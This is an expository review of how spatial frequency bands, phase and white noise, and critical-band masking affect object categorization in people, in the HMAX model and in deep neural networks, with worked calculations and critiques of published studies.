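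*What you need to know about the state-of-the-art computational models of object-vision* (2014) traces the idea behind HMAX to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who from 1959 described two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular position and angle, while a complex cell still responds if the edge shifts slightly. In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio built a model from alternating layers of such units. Ashtiani and colleagues used a 2007 version by Thomas Serre, Poggio and others.

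Deep networks had overtaken HMAX by then. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 models, including HMAX and a deep network, with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain represents objects. Models that categorized better also resembled the cortex more. HMAX is now mainly of historical interest, but it suits a study of spatial frequency because an experimenter can switch off some of its filters.

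### HMAX, layer by layer

The first layer, S1, consists of Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges:

G(x, y) = exp[−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)] · cos(2πx′/λ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, λ is the width of one light-dark cycle in pixels, σ sets the size of the patch and γ its elongation. The program places the filter at every position in the image, multiplies it by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A large total means the brightness there changes at about that scale and orientation. On a picture of a duck, a small filter responds along the sharp edge of the bill, and a large one responds to the whole neck against the background. There are 16 filter sizes, from 7 to 37 pixels across, and four orientations, so S1 turns one picture into 64 maps.

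The second layer, C1, keeps only the strongest response within each small neighbourhood and across each pair of adjacent filter sizes. This reduces the 16 sizes to eight and lets an edge move by a few pixels without changing the output.

For the third layer, S2, the program cuts random patches out of the C1 maps of its training pictures and stores them. A stored patch is a small arrangement of edges, such as the lines where a duck's bill meets its head. For each new picture, the program slides every stored patch across its C1 maps and scores the match at each position. In the standard model, the score for a region X and a stored patch P is exp(−β‖X − P‖²), where β sets how strict the comparison is. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the region and patch differ more. Ashtiani and colleagues describe this step as a convolution, which multiplies the patch and the region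 point by point and sums the results.

The last layer, C2, keeps each patch's best score from anywhere in the picture. The resulting list of numbers records how strongly each feature is present but not where. A separate classifier then labels the picture, and no earlier step depends on the labels. *Efficient Implementation of a Recognition System Using the Cortex Ventral Stream Model* (2017) uses a simple linear classifier. Ashtiani and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training picture with the most similar list and copies its label.

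### Restricting the models to one band

In their first model, Ashtiani and colleagues fed intact pictures into HMAX and kept only some of the filter sizes. The two finest C1 maps were the high band, the next four the intermediate band and the two coarsest the low band. They stored 1,000 patches in each of 11 sizes from every map they kept, so the intermediate band had twice as many patches as each of the others.

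Ashtiani and colleagues don't convert these filters into cycles per image, so the approximate values below are based on the wavelengths that *Fast Neuromimetic Object Recognition using FPGA Outperforms GPU Implementations* (2015) lists for the same 16 filter sizes, and on the pictures' height of 140 pixels.

| Band in the first model | Filter widths (pixels) | Wavelengths (pixels) | Centre frequencies (cycles per image) | Stored patches |
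|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31–37 | 20.1–25.0 | 6–7 | 22,000 |
| Intermediate | 15–29 | 8.7–18.5 | 8–16 | 44,000 |
| High | 7–13 | 3.9–7.4 | 19–36 | 22,000 |

The model's frequency bands differ from those shown to people. By the stated cut-offs, the high band in the human experiment began at 55 cycles per image, well above the model's finest filter. The model's high band is closer to the upper end of the human low band, which was 22 cycles per image by the stated cut-off, or 38 based on the pixel count.

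The second model was a check on the filtering method. It dropped S1 and C1, used pictures filtered with the same Gaussian functions as in the human experiment, and cut 1,000 patches of each of the 11 sizes directly from them. The rest of the procedure was the same. The match with the human experiment is still uncertain, because a picture 140 pixels high can hold only 70 cycles vertically. The cut-offs fell at about 18 and 42 cycles per image if Ashtiani and colleagues filtered the pictures after shrinking them, but if they filtered first, shrinking would have removed most of the high band.

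### The same ordering as in people

Each model did the same nine pairwise tasks as the human participants, with 200 training pictures per category and another 400 test pictures in total. (The paper describes a collection of only 200 pictures per category, half as many as this split needs. The test pictures can't all have been training pictures, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would then have matched each picture to itself and made no errors.) The training and test pictures always came from the same band, and the published accuracies are averages over ten runs.

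The first model distinguished animals from cars best in the low band. It became more accurate at distinguishing birds from cats or dogs, and ducks from pigeons, as frequency rose. In the low and intermediate bands, it was more accurate at the basic level than at the subordinate level, and in the high band its accuracy was similar at all three levels. People had shown the same ordering. The second model was less accurate overall, which Ashtiani and colleagues attributed to the missing layers, but its accuracy followed the same trends.

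In both models, as in people, the effect of frequency depended on the level of categorization (F = 93 for the first model, 42 for the second and 10.5 for people). Ten runs of one model on the same set of images vary much less than ten people do, and lower variation alone raises F, so the larger values are not evidence that this dependence was stronger in the models.

### A duck, a pigeon and a car in eight numbers

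A toy example shows how the ordering can arise from the pictures alone. Divide a side view into eight columns and write down the height of the object in each, from front to back. With invented but plausible numbers:

- stored duck: 1, 5, 4, 6, 6, 6, 4, 2
- stored pigeon: 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 5, 3, 3
- stored car: 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5, 5

Replacing each pair of neighbouring columns with its average blurs these outlines. The duck and the pigeon both become 3, 5, 6, 3, while the car becomes 5, 7, 7, 5. The fine detail is what the averaging removes, such as the step from the duck's low bill to its high head.

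Suppose a new duck is half a unit taller in every column. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares it with each of the three stored outlines by summing the squared differences over the eight columns.

| Squared distance from the new duck to | Blurred outline | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| the stored duck | 2 | 0 |
| the stored pigeon | 2 | 14 |
| the stored car | 14 | 12 |

The classifier easily rules out the car from the blurred outline alone but cannot tell the duck from the pigeon. It gets both decisions right from the fine detail alone, and by similar margins, much as the three levels had similar results in the high band.

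### Does the information in each band explain the human results?

Ashtiani and colleagues argue that the human pattern could have come either from the information in each band or from the way the brain processes different frequencies. Their models have no separate fast and slow pathways and no feedback, yet their accuracies follow the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the pattern is mainly due to the information in the bands. They also take the result as support for their view that people categorize at the superordinate level first.

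The first half of this argument is reasonable, but it shows only that this ordering can be obtained from these pictures without a special neural mechanism. The brain could still have one, and there is evidence that frequency matters to how the brain responds. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, recorded from 266 neurons in two macaques. They could identify the lowest of five frequency bands from the neurons' activity about 13 milliseconds earlier than the highest. A neuron's frequency preference also predicted how well a group of similar neurons distinguished faces or other objects from scrambled pictures. They did not find this link in standard deep networks.

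The argument about which level comes first is weaker. Ashtiani and colleagues acknowledge that their models provide no information about processing time, so evidence for the order in which frequencies arrive has to come from other research.

The model results also measure how much information the filtered images contain, whereas the human experiment came closer to measuring which frequencies people rely on. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) found in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that the two can differ greatly. They tested VGG-16, a deep network trained on sharp photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among its top five.

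| Training of VGG-16 | Sharp pictures | Heavily blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 91% | 61% |
| Further training on sharp and heavily blurred pictures | 91% | 88% |
| Further training on heavily blurred pictures only | 16% | 88% |

The blurred pictures contained most of the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use it. Ashtiani and colleagues' models resemble the network in the last row, since they also trained on a single band. The human participants had seen mostly sharp images all their lives and had only a short practice session. They might have told blurred ducks from blurred pigeons more accurately after studying 200 of each.

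The filter frequencies also suggest that missing information is probably not the whole reason for the human errors. The first model separated ducks from pigeons about as well as animals from cars using filters centred between 19 and 36 cycles per image. The low-band pictures that people saw still had between a quarter and two thirds of their amplitude in that range by the stated cut-offs, and more by the pixel count. The pictures that people found hardest therefore contained some of the information the model used. That information was fainter there, though, which is a greater handicap for a person with 12.5 milliseconds to look than for a program, and the model's small filters also respond to frequencies above their centres.

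Ashtiani and colleagues titled an earlier version of their paper *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), but the published title replaces "requires" with the weaker "relies more on". Neither verb is quite right for the models, because a better classifier might get more out of the low band. An ideal observer calculation avoids this problem by finding the best performance that the available information allows. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) apply this approach to deep networks in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*.

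A model can also match people's accuracy while making different errors. If a person and a model each misclassify 20 of the same 100 pictures, they might share all 20 errors or none, and would share about four by chance. Ashtiani and colleagues compare averages for each band and level, and describe the human and model accuracies as strongly correlated without giving a coefficient. They do not compare answers to individual pictures, so people and the models may have confused different ducks with pigeons.

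The models' subordinate result, like the human one, comes from a single pair. A useful further test would be to run the same models on Harel and Bentin's faces and airplanes. If the models reproduced the reversal people showed between the two, the case for an explanation based on information would be much stronger.

### Deep networks at the three levels

No published study appears to have tested an ordinary deep network in every band at all three levels. Sharifizadeh, Ganjtabesh and Nowzari-Dalini (2021) came closest in *Enhancing efficiency of object recognition in different categorization levels by reinforcement learning*. They built a spiking network, in which units send brief pulses and stronger edges produce earlier pulses. It has the same four-layer plan as HMAX, but unlike HMAX, it learns its stored features by trial and error, adjusting its connections after right and wrong answers,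 and the first unit to fire determines the category.

Sharifizadeh and colleagues tested this network, and a version without the reward signal, on three image collections. Accuracy at the superordinate level was high in every band. At the basic level it fell most in the low band, and at the subordinate level it fell in both the low and intermediate bands. Accuracy on high-band images was about the same as on intact images at all three levels. This extends the earlier result from one subordinate pair to between 8 and 24 subordinate categories, although the levels aren't defined the same way in every collection. "Cat" and "dog" are subordinate categories in one collection, while in another the subordinate categories are individual objects, such as one particular toy horse, photographed from different angles.

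They also tested HMAX and AlexNet, the deep network that made the approach popular in 2012, but with only one band per level. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, the results were:

| Task and band | Number of categories | Chance | HMAX | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate, low band | 2 | 50% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Basic, intermediate band | 4 | 25% | 73.5% | 78.7% |
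| Subordinate, high band | 8 | 12.5% | 62.9% | 66.4% |

We can't infer anything about the effect of frequency from the decline, because the frequency band, the categorization level and the number of possible answers all change together. Sharifizadeh and colleagues don't report a test of AlexNet on ducks and pigeons in the low band, so we don't know whether it would have done better or worse there.

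Other studies of deep networks address part of the question. De Cesarei and colleagues tested four networks on filtered pictures, but only on animals versus vehicles. In *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, Verosky and Cheung tested the network ResNet-50 on animals versus objects, using test images that included low-pass and high-pass pictures. Vahabie and Dehaqani (2025) report monkey data at all three levels in *The impact of spatial frequency on hierarchical category representation*.

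Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, compared basic and subordinate categories in a deep network, but they blurred the training pictures and left the test pictures sharp. They trained ResNet-50 on basic-level categories, starting with strong blur and reducing it over the first 50 passes through the data, and then trained it further on sharp ImageNet pictures. This network was more accurate on both basic and subordinate categories than one trained without blur. The advantage appeared only with greyscale pictures, and it shrank under a more efficient training schedule. The result suggests that coarse structure can help a network learn fine distinctions, even if coarse structure alone would not be enough to make those distinctions.

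## How noise changes the information left in each band

Unlike filtering, which removes a band from a picture, noise leaves every band in place but makes the information in it less reliable. The noise's spectrum determines which bands it degrades most. White noise, which looks like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, mainly obscures fine detail. It therefore tests something different from the phase noise that Ashtiani and colleagues used, which degrades all frequencies about equally.

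### White noise and the spectrum of natural images

The power of natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, derives the exponent from the assumption that zooming in or out leaves the statistics of images unchanged. Stepping back from a scene until everything looks half as large moves the energy between 2 and 4 cycles per degree to between 4 and 8, so those two octaves must hold equal energy. In the Fourier plane, the gratings of frequency s lie on a ring of circumference 2πs, so if each has power g(s), the energy in the octave above f is

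E(f) = ∫ g(s) · 2πs ds, from s = f to s = 2f

With g(s) = C/s², this comes to 2πC · ln 2, whatever the value of f.

Field checked the prediction on six photographs of natural scenery from England and Greece. The energy per octave varied from picture to picture, but no octave consistently held more than the others. Some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, probably would not fit the prediction.

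White noise has the same power N at every frequency. The octave above f covers an area of 3πf² in the Fourier plane, so it contains noise energy of 3πf²N, which quadruples with each octave. The signal-to-noise ratio, the image's energy divided by the noise's energy, therefore falls fourfold per octave. In this example, the noise is just strong enough to match the image in the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where people are most sensitive to noise:

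| Octave (cycles per image) | Image energy | White-noise energy | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–14 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 14–28 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 28–56 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 56–112 | 16 | 64 | 1/4 |

Averaging pixels shows why coarse structure survives noise. Replacing each two-by-two block of pixels with its mean barely changes a broad patch of shade but cuts noise power to a quarter, because the random errors partly cancel.

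The image and the noise have equal power at the frequency √(C/N). *Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025), a paper about climate maps, describes the spectrum of a noisy map as dominated by signal below this crossover and by noise above it. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples its power and lowers the crossover by an octave. According to *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing*, the best linear filter for recovering a signal from noise cuts off roughly where the signal-to-noise ratio crosses 1. For a natural image in white noise, this filter is low-pass, so an observer who uses it ends up with a blurred picture.

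The factor of four depends on the exponent. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026), a paper on image generators that remove noise step by step, lets the exponent vary from image to image. The ratio would fall 2.8-fold per octave with an exponent of 1.5 and 5.7-fold with an exponent of 2.5.

### Which decisions white noise should disrupt first

For the pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars, white noise should disrupt subordinate decisions first, then basic ones, and superordinate ones last. We infer this from the filtering results, since Ashtiani and colleagues did not test white noise. In the toy example of eight-column outlines, noise that hid the fine detail would leave the new duck equally close to the stored duck and the stored pigeon, but still far from the car.

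The same reasoning predicts a different order for other pictures. Harel and Bentin's participants could tell Chinese from Israeli faces fairly well after low-pass filtering, so moderate white noise should do little harm to that subordinate decision. It should do more harm to the living/non-living decision that Craddock and colleagues tested, because people did worse with low-pass pictures than with high-pass ones.

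The inference also assumes that observers don't know exactly what to look for. An ideal observer choosing between two known pictures could add up weak evidence from every fine grating. Each octave has four times as many gratings as the one below it, which exactly offsets the lower signal-to-noise ratio of each grating if the two pictures differ by the same energy in every octave. People sorting many different ducks and pigeons can't add up the evidence this way, because they don't know where each feather will appear.

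### How experimenters make phase noise

In *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) made phase noise by adding a random shift to the phase of each grating in a photograph, without changing the amplitudes. They drew each shift from between −ω and +ω, and made the noise stronger by increasing ω from 0° to 180°.

Shifting a grating by an angle δ splits it into two parts:

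A cos(θ + δ) = A cos δ · cos θ − A sin δ · sin θ

Here θ is the grating's original phase at each point in the picture. The first part is the original grating at reduced strength. The second has the same frequency but is shifted by a quarter cycle, so it acts as noise. Their energies are proportional to cos²δ and sin²δ, which add to 1, so the energy at each frequency stays the same.

The average of cos δ over the whole range is sin ω / ω, with ω in radians. At ±90° this is 0.64. Its square is the share of the energy that still follows the original picture, about 41 percent, and the other 59 percent is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 0.7 in every octave, whereas under white noise it falls steeply as spatial frequency rises. White noise hides a duck's feathers well before its outline. Under phase noise, the duck loses contrast at every scale as cloudy streaks spread over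 the bird and the background.

Phase noise also changes other properties of a picture. *Parametric study of EEG sensitivity to phase noise during face processing* shows that the brightness values of a fully scrambled face follow a bell curve, while those of an intact face have a skewed distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Equal steps of noise may also look unequal to a viewer. In *The relation of phase noise and luminance contrast to overt attention*, people's judgments of whether a picture was a natural outdoor scene depended on these finer statistics in a highly nonlinear way.

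Ashtiani and colleagues used a method similar to the one in *An objective method for measuring face detection thresholds* (Ales, Farzin and colleagues, 2012). The 2012 method gives each grating a random target phase and moves its actual phase part of the way there, taking the shorter route around the circle. That route is at most 180°, so moving 50 percent of the way shifts the phase by up to ±90°. If Ashtiani and colleagues' percentages mean the same thing, their noise levels of 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent correspond to ranges of ±36°, ±54°, ±72° and ±90°, and to signal-to-noise ratios of about 7, 2.8, 1.3 and 0.7.

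### Animals and faces in phase noise

Wichmann and colleagues showed two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. Thirteen people saw greyscale pictures and another thirteen saw colour ones. They were almost always right with phase noise of ±90° and got about three quarters or more right at ±120°. At ±180°, where only the amplitudes carry information, they did barely better than guessing. Colour improved accuracy by two or three percentage points.

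Phase noise weakens edges, so lower contrast might explain the errors. To check, Wichmann and colleagues also showed the pictures without phase noise but at reduced contrast. People did better with these than with phase noise that should have reduced local contrast by the same amount. The researchers conclude that phase noise also causes errors by disrupting edges and object boundaries.

However, the two conditions were slightly mismatched in contrast. Wichmann and colleagues used the cosine of the average phase shift, which gives a remaining contrast of 0.50 at ±120°, but the average of the cosines is 0.41. This made the low-contrast pictures somewhat too easy, which may account for part of the difference. Their conclusion is still plausible, because phase noise turns the lost contrast into misplaced structure, and simply lowering the contrast does not.

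Ales and colleagues measured how much phase structure people need to notice a face. In a third of the trials, a face emerged from scrambled noise over 20 seconds, and the rest contained no face. Ten adults pressed a key when they saw a face. The faces varied in size, position and viewpoint. On average, people responded when the picture had 45 percent of its phase structure, although the average for individual faces ranged from 33 to 73 percent. An EEG response specific to the face appeared abruptly at 30 to 35 percent. The key presses may have come later partly because people took time to respond, while the picture gained about 5 percentage points of phase structure every second.

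### The noise experiments at three levels of categorization

Ashtiani and colleagues repeated all their experiments with phase noise added, with the same number of participants per task. In one set of experiments, people saw unfiltered pictures at the four noise levels. In the other, they saw filtered pictures, with 20 pictures for each combination of band and noise level.

Accuracy fell as noise increased (F = 243.8, p = 0.0001), and reaction times rose (F = 156.3, p = 0.0001). But the bands kept the same order at every level of categorization. People still told animals from cars most accurately in the low band, even with 50 percent noise, and their accuracy on the basic and subordinate tasks rose from the low band to the high band. Responses remained slowest in the high band and at the subordinate level.

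The effect of noise on accuracy did not differ significantly between levels of categorization. It differed slightly between frequency bands (F = 1.86, p = 0.038), which is weak evidence that noise reduced accuracy more in some bands than in others.

Both feature-based models also became less accurate as noise increased, and both kept the same ordering of bands. Ashtiani and colleagues report no statistical tests for the models in noise. As in the tests without noise, the models were trained and tested on the same kind of pictures, so these results measure the information left in each band.

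Given the type of noise used, it is not very surprising that the ordering persisted. Ashtiani and colleagues chose phase noise over white noise because its energy is proportional to the image's energy at each frequency. Phase noise therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor in every band, so an observer who had relied on one band more than another would have little reason to switch.

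### Does this rule out a ceiling effect?

Ashtiani and colleagues added the noise mainly to rule out a ceiling effect. Without noise, people told animals from cars very accurately in all three bands. These near-perfect scores could have hidden an advantage for high frequencies like the one at the other two levels, which a harder task should reveal.

No such advantage appeared, which is good evidence against this version of the objection only if the noise lowered superordinate accuracy well below the ceiling. Wichmann and colleagues' participants were almost perfect at ±90°, probably the strongest noise that Ashtiani and colleagues used, but they saw each picture for four times as long and with no mask afterwards. The lack of a significant interaction between noise and level also suggests that superordinate accuracy fell about as much as accuracy at the other levels.

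The statistics don't support the stronger claim that noise left the pattern unchanged. The three-way interaction directly tests whether noise altered how the effect of frequency depended on the level. Ashtiani and colleagues write that all the remaining interactions were significant, but the numbers they list don't include this one. If it was significant, the pattern changed to some degree.

The analysis may also have missed an interaction between noise and level. Its degrees of freedom (59 and 540) fit 60 separate groups of ten, although each participant contributed to several noise levels. Comparing each participant's results across those noise levels would usually have been more sensitive.

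Equal drops in accuracy can also correspond to unequal drops in sensitivity (d′). Suppose noise lowered accuracy from 98 to 90 percent in one task and from 75 to 67 percent in another. Accuracy would fall by 8 points in both, but for an unbiased observer d′ would fall by about 1.5 in the first task and 0.5 in the second.

Even a complete answer to the ceiling objection would leave the effects of white noise unknown. Phase noise affects all the bands alike, so it can't show whether people lose the subordinate distinction first when noise mainly obscures fine detail. Measuring the effect of noise in only one octave requires critical-band masking.

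### Natural and man-made scenes

In *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, Loschky and Larson (2008) found that noise did interact with the level of categorization. They showed 160 students scenes from eight categories, such as forests, coasts, streets and tall buildings, for 24 milliseconds each. Half judged whether a basic-level name matched the scene, and the other half judged whether "natural" or "man-made" did. Each student saw only one of five amounts of phase noise.

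Loschky and Larson measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without noise, students scored 0.97 on the superordinate task (natural versus man-made) and 0.93 on the basic categories. The superordinate task stayed easier up to a noise setting of 0.4, but the basic task was easier at 0.6 and above. With completely random phases, students scored 0.53 on the superordinate task and 0.62 on the basic one. Noise and task interacted significantly (F = 7.58, p < 0.001).

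The reversal came largely because students tended to call heavily scrambled scenes, which have no sharp edges, natural. In the fully scrambled condition, 15 of 16 students classified one tall building as natural. Performance on the superordinate task therefore fell because the noise removed a specific cue, not necessarily because broad categories are more vulnerable to noise. The remaining amplitudes were enough to reliably separate only a few pairs of categories, such as coasts, whose main lines are horizontal, and tall buildings, whose main lines are vertical.

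These noise settings are on a different scale from Ashtiani and colleagues' percentages. According to Ales and colleagues, Loschky and Larson's method moves half the gratings the long way around the circle. The shifts at a setting of 0.4 therefore range up to ±144°, and at 0.5 no trace of the original remains on average. That fits Loschky and Larson's finding that scene recognition broke down between 0.4 and 0.6. The table uses the formula for the average shift to put the studies on one scale.

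| Study and noise setting | Range of phase shifts | Signal-to-noise ratio in every octave | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 20% | ±36° | 7 | same ordering of bands as without noise |
| Loschky and Larson, 0.2 | ±72° | 1.3 | superordinate task easier |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 50% | ±90° | 0.7 | same ordering of bands as without noise |
| Wichmann and colleagues, ±90° | ±90° | 0.7 | almost perfect animal detection |
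| Ales and colleagues, 45% of phase structure | ±99° | 0.5 | average point at which people reported a face |
| Wichmann and colleagues, ±120° | ±120° | 0.2 | about 75% correct or better |
| Loschky and Larson, 0.4 | ±144° | 0.06 | superordinate task still easier |
| Loschky and Larson, 0.6 | ±216° | almost 0 | basic-level task easier |

On this scale, the two studies that varied both noise and category level don't conflict. Loschky and Larson found the superordinate task easier until noise reached the point where the order reversed. Ashtiani and colleagues also found it easier, and their strongest noise was well short of that point.

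Blurring a picture or turning it upside down can also separate broad decisions from finer ones. The Temporal Dynamics Learning Center describes experiments by Michael Mack, Isabel Gauthier, Javid Sadr and Thomas Palmeri on detecting that an object is present and recognizing what it is. The two can take equally long with ordinary pictures, but people could detect blurred or upside-down objects before they could categorize them.

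## Masking one frequency band at a time in people and neural networks

Critical-band masking confines noise to one octave at a time, so it can isolate the octave an observer depends on. Phase noise and white noise cannot do this because they affect the whole spectrum at once.

### From tones to letters

The method comes from research on hearing, where Harvey Fletcher used it around 1940 to study how the ear separates frequencies. The ear behaves like a row of overlapping filters, each tuned to a narrow range of frequencies. Noise makes a tone harder to hear only if it passes through the same filters as the tone. The range of frequencies where this happens is called the tone's critical band. *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023) puts the width of one filter at roughly a quarter of an octave.

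Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied the method to letters. Vision scientists already knew that people detect gratings with filters tuned to spatial frequency. Detecting a grating only requires telling a pattern from a blank, whereas naming a letter requires choosing among many learned categories. Letters also contain a wide range of frequencies. Solomon and Pelli left the letters intact, filtered the noise, and found that people identify letters through a single band. In 2002 Najib Majaj, Pelli and others reported the same for a range of fonts, alphabets and sizes.

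Later papers disagree about how wide this band is. Subramanian and colleagues call it one octave wide, but they also quote 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves from the 2002 study. *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (Chung, Legge and Tjan, 2002) gives about two octaves for the 1994 result.

The band also shifts with letter size. *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) reports that the most useful frequency rises from 1.7 cycles per letter for letters 0.16 degrees high to 7.7 for letters 16 degrees high. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* gives the underlying rule, which is that the channel's frequency grows only as the 2/3 power of line frequency (the number of strokes per degree). When a letter is enlarged 100 times, its line frequency falls 100-fold, but the channel's frequency falls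 only about 22-fold in cycles per degree. In cycles per letter, the channel's frequency therefore rises about 4.6-fold, which matches the measured values.

### Sixteen categories and seven bands of noise

Subramanian and colleagues (2023) used the method on photographs. They cropped 1,100 ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, converted them to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20 percent of the original. The low contrast let them add strong noise without pushing many pixels past pure black or white, which would have distorted the noise's spectrum.

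They then added Gaussian noise filtered into one of seven bands, each an octave wide, with stated centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some pictures had no noise. Each combination of band and strength had about 31 pictures.

Fourteen people recruited online each sorted all 1,100 pictures into 16 categories by clicking buttons. Five categories were animals, five were vehicles and six were everyday objects such as clocks and knives. Participants had unlimited time and received feedback only on the first 50 trials. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 percent on pictures without noise.

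The networks did the same task without further training. Most of them classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the labels belonging to each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest average as the answer. They excluded 12 of the 88 available networks for scoring below 50 percent on the grey, low-contrast pictures even without noise, which left 76.

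### Turning thresholds into a channel

For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50 percent and converted it to a score. A threshold of 0.02 scores 4, 0.04 scores 3, 0.08 scores 2 and 0.16 scores 1, so each extra point means that half as much noise is enough to lower accuracy to 50 percent. The score is 0 if the observer stays above 50 percent even in the strongest noise.

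Numbering the bands k = 0 to 6 from coarse to fine, they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

f(k) = A · exp[−(k − μ)² / (2σ²)]

The channel's position and width follow from μ and σ:

centre frequency = 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves

The first formula starts at the lowest band and doubles the frequency with each step. The second gives the width of the bell curve at half its height.

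For the human average, the fit gave μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. The centre is 1.75 × 2^4.5, or 39.6 cycles per image, and the bandwidth is 2 × 0.42 × 1.177, or 0.99 octaves. Half an octave on either side of the centre spans about 28 to 56 cycles per image, the range called the "human channel" in earlier sections.

For ResNet-50, a widely used deep network, μ = 4.49 and σ = 1.69. The same calculation gives a centre of 39.3 cycles per image, almost the same as for people, but a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves, which extends from about 10 cycles per image to beyond the finest detail the image can hold.

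| Centre of the noise band (cycles per image) | Noise that reduces people to 50% | Noise that reduces ResNet-50 to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 7 | above 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 14 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 56 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 112 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |

### Noise that people ignore

Suppose someone adds noise of strength 0.1 to a picture of a duck. In the band at 14 cycles per image, the noise looks like soft blotches, with each pair of light and dark patches spanning about 16 pixels. At 112 cycles per image, it looks like grain as fine as the pixels allow. By the thresholds in the table, people would still name most pictures with either kind of noise correctly, while ResNet-50 would get fewer than half right. The network's channel is wide in the sense that it fails on noise at frequencies where people largely tolerate it.

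All 76 networks had wider channels than people did. They included convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across the picture, and vision transformers, which compare patches from all over it. Some had learned from labels and others without them. Subramanian and colleagues report widths from 2.30 octaves, for the transformer ViT-B, to 5.98, for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. They describe the network channel as two to four times as wide as the human one and relate its properties to shape bias and adversarial robustness.

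The ends of that range are less reliable than the general result. In the supplement's table of fits, ViT-B has a bandwidth of 3.5 octaves, while a large EfficientNet has the narrowest channel, at 2.3 octaves. Several networks in the table exceed 5.98 octaves. The supplement also lists the adversarially trained network, named as the widest, as one of 12 networks that were too inaccurate to test. Many networks have identical fits because their thresholds can take only five values.

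Most of the networks' centre frequencies lie between about 24 and 56 cycles per image, on both sides of the human value. So the networks in this test were vulnerable to masking over a wider range of frequencies than people were, around a similar centre, rather than simply preferring finer detail.

### Width and overall tolerance

The bandwidth formula makes observers who tolerate more noise in every band appear to have a narrower channel, because a band's score stops at 0 when even the strongest noise impairs performance too little. This affects almost every comparison made with the formula. The next table gives invented scores for three observers who weight the bands identically. The second tolerates twice as much noise as the first, and the third four times as much.

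| Noise band (cycles per image) | First observer | Twice as tolerant | Four times as tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 56 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 112 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Width at half height | 4 octaves | 3 octaves | 2 octaves |

ResNet-50 and people differ in a similar way. The network's threshold doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06, one band away from its two most sensitive bands. People's threshold at least doubles over the same distance, from 0.08 to above 0.16, the strongest noise tested. Part of the fourfold difference in bandwidth may therefore come from ResNet-50 being more easily disrupted in general. The network does fail in noise that people can ignore, but the scores can't establish how much wider a range of frequencies it relies on.

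### The human channel revisited

The estimated width of one octave for people is imprecise. The fitted curve gives people a score of 2 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image and practically 0 in the other five. Two non-zero scores can't determine a curve with three adjustable parameters. For instance, a taller curve with A = 8 and σ = 0.30 passes through the same points but is 0.7 octaves wide. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves.

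*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data from the same 14 people. Its model predicts whether each answer is right or wrong, which avoids the coarse scores. The paper also defines bandwidth differently, as the range of frequencies where halving accuracy takes no more than twice the minimum noise power. By this definition, the human channel is about 1.5 octaves wide.

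They contrast this with "around four octaves" for deep networks, but that figure comes from the 2023 study and uses its older definition. Doubling the power multiplies the standard deviation by √2, which is half a point on the old scale. The fitted curve for ResNet-50 stays within half a point of its peak over about 1.9 octaves. This conversion is rough because it relies on a smooth curve fitted to coarse scores, but it suggests that a like-for-like comparison would show a much smaller gap than 1.5 versus 4 octaves.

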